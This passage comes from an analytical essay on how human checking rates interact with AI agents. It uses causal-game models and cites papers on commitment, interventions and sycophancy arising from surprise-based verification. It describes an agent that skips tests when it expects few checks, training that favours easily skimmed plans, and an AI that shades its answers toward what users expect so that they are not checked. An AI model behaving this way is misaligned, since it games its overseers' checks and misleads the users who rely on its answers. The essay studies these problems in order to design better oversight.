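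One remedy is to plant known errors and see how many the reviewers catch, which both Mitchell and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommend. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, we can estimate from the 18 failures they found that there are 90 in total. This works only if the planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, and people can't plant kinds of error they haven't thought of. A kind of failure that people never detect has no arrow to c, so the loop doesn't regulate it, however well it controls the failures people can see.

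### When the rules change

The two equations describe how people and the agent behave under the current rules. If a company announces that it will check more, the developer may retrain the agent in response, and the coefficient of −0.5 may no longer hold. The agent can also change without an announcement. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favor confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make reviewers even less careful. They describe this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

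*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a framework for such cases. A causal game is a causal graph in which some variables are decisions and others are the payoffs that the decision-makers want to maximize. Its mechanised graph adds a second node for every variable, representing the rule or probabilities that determine it. For a decision, this mechanism node is the decision rule, such as "check a quarter of all tasks". Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each rule depends on. If the reviewer's and the agent's best rules depend on each other, the two rules form a cycle, although the graph of a single task has none.

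A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules in which each is a best response to the others, though the framework allows other assumptions about how agents choose. If there are several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues give the answer for each instead of adding a rule for choosing one.

An intervention can come before or after the agents choose their rules. In the main example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. If every worker is sent to university after the hiring system has chosen its rule, the worker's average payoff is −1.5 in some equilibria and 3.5 in others, because the old rule may reject graduates. If the intervention comes first, the system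 can adapt. A degree no longer distinguishes hard-working workers from lazy ones, so the system's best choice is to hire everyone, and the average payoff is 3.5.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) interprets this distinction in terms of repeated rounds. A change that applies in every round, so that agents can learn from it, is an intervention on a mechanism node, while a change in a single round after learning has finished is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The paper allows cycles only among the mechanism nodes and uses the theory of Bongers and colleagues to handle them. It also notes that a trained model with fixed weights usually won't adapt to a change in the consequences of its actions, while the training process that produced it would. So whether an AI system can respond to a new checking rate depends on whether someone retrains it.

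### A higher checking rate in the loop and in the game

To compare the two approaches, suppose the coding agent either tests its code or skips the tests. In training, the agent loses 1 point of reward for testing, because testing takes time, and 4 points if a reviewer finds untested code. A check costs the company 1, and untested code that nobody checks costs it 5. These numbers are again invented.

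The agent earns more reward by skipping the tests if reviewers check less than 25% of tasks, and by running them if reviewers check more. Checking is worth the cost to the company only if the agent skips tests in more than 20% of tasks. In the only equilibrium, reviewers check 25% of tasks and the agent skips tests in 20%.

Now the company raises the checking rate to 35%. The table, in percentage points, compares the game with a linear loop that has the same averages and our earlier coefficients.

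| Model and intervention | Tasks checked | Tasks without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 25% | 20% |
| Linear loop, checking held at 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Linear loop, 10 points added to the checking equation | 32% | 16% |
| Game, agent can't adapt | 35% | 20% |
| Game, agent adapts | 35% | 0% |
| Game, agent and reviewers both adapt | 25% | 20% |

If nobody retrains the agent, it skips tests as often as before, and reviewers find more of the untested code. If training takes the new checking rate into account, the agent always tests. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, and reviewers who are free to choose would stop. The rate therefore stays at 35% only if the company commits to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) represents commitment as an intervention that fixes one player's decision rule before the other players choose theirs.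 In our game, commitment lowers the company's average cost per task from 1 to 0.35.

Mishra and colleagues also handle changes that only some agents know about. They order the agents by what each one knows, and fix each agent's rule before applying the changes it doesn't know about. For example, this covers a developer who retrains the agent for the new checking rate while the reviewers still rely on what they know about the old version.

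The choice of experiment matters for the same reason. If the manager adds checks to randomly chosen tasks while the agent's weights stay fixed, the experiment will correctly show no effect on how often that agent skips tests. To learn what a permanent change would do, the manager would have to vary the checking rate between training runs. The −0.5 from the earlier lottery likewise applies only to changes that the agent and the team can respond to as they did during the lottery.

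In the game's equilibrium, halving the payoff that reviewers lose by checking does not make them check more. They still check 25% of tasks, but the agent skips tests in only 10%, down from 20%. If the agent's penalty instead rises from 4 to 5, it still skips tests in 20% of tasks, and reviewers check only 20%, down from 25%. As in the bathtub, each side's equation determines the other side's variable.

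A weakness of the game is that the two sides may never reach the equilibrium. If each in turn switches completely to its best response, they cycle forever: no checks, no tests, checks on everything, tests on everything, then no checks again. Real reviewers and training runs adjust more gradually, and finding out whether they settle requires an unrolled model.

### Checking the answers that surprise us

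Both models represent checking as a single rate, but people choose what to check. They may accept an AI system's answer when it matches what they already thought and look it up when it surprises them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this habit can make sycophantic answers the best strategy for an AI company, even if nobody rewards agreement.

In their model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable than advertised on the user's topic. The user can't observe its reliability directly and judges it from the answers. The company decides in advance how the AI turns its own estimate into an answer, and it wants the user to believe that the AI is as reliable as advertised.

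We might expect such a company to prefer answers that agree with the user. But a reliable source has strong evidence and often moves far from what the user expected, while an unreliable one has weak evidence, so its honest estimates stay close to the user's expectation. To look reliable, the AI has to exaggerate. If users check every answer with the same probability a, the best policy multiplies the distance from the user's expectation by a number k that satisfies

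1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = aβ_L(k − 1)/(1 − β_H).

Here β_H is the weight an AI as good as advertised would give to its own evidence rather than to the user's expectation, and β_L is the weight the actual AI should give to its own evidence. Cheng and Reshidi use β_H = 0.97 and β_L = 0.3. Suppose the user expects a drug to shorten an illness by 4 days and the AI's own estimate is 6 days. Without checks, k is 1.8 and the AI answers 7.6 days. If users check a quarter of all answers, k is 1.19 and the AI answers 6.4 days. Even if they check every answer, k is 1.06 and the AI answers 6.1 days.

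The result changes when the probability of a check rises with surprise. Each check hurts the less reliable AI, because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so answers that are less likely to be checked become more attractive. In the paper's numerical example, users never check an answer that exactly matches their expectation, and the probability of a check rises steeply towards 25% for more surprising answers. Under the best policy, about 85% of answers are then closer to the user's expectation than the AI's own estimate is. Only the most surprising answers are exaggerated, because the probability of a check hardly rises any further for them.

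Cheng and Reshidi prove that the best policy is sycophantic for some answers whenever users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. If the advertised reliability is high enough, the best policy is sycophantic across any given range in which checking rises with surprise. They also prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers optimal, because a small departure from honesty brings a negligible penalty when someone checks it but makes the answers look slightly more like those of a better AI.

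This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test whether companies or their training methods behave this way. Researchers could test its prediction that, with the advertised reliability fixed, sycophancy should fade both on topics where the AI is almost as reliable as advertised and on topics where it has almost no information.

The model also leaves out half of the loop, because the company responds to how users check, but users don't change their checking when they learn how the company responds. In a causal game, the users' checking rule and the company's response rule would both be mechanism nodes, with arrows in both directions between them. A user who understood the incentive towards agreement might start to check some of the answers that agree with them, which would weaken that incentive. But by the theorem for constant checking, a user who checked all answers equally often would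 get exaggerated answers instead.

This complicates the lesson from Turan's simulation for a company with few reviewers. Such a company has good reason to check only some of the output, but the effect depends on how it selects what to check. Selecting answers that look wrong to the reviewer rewards a system for telling reviewers what they expect, whereas selecting actions that could do serious damage does not.
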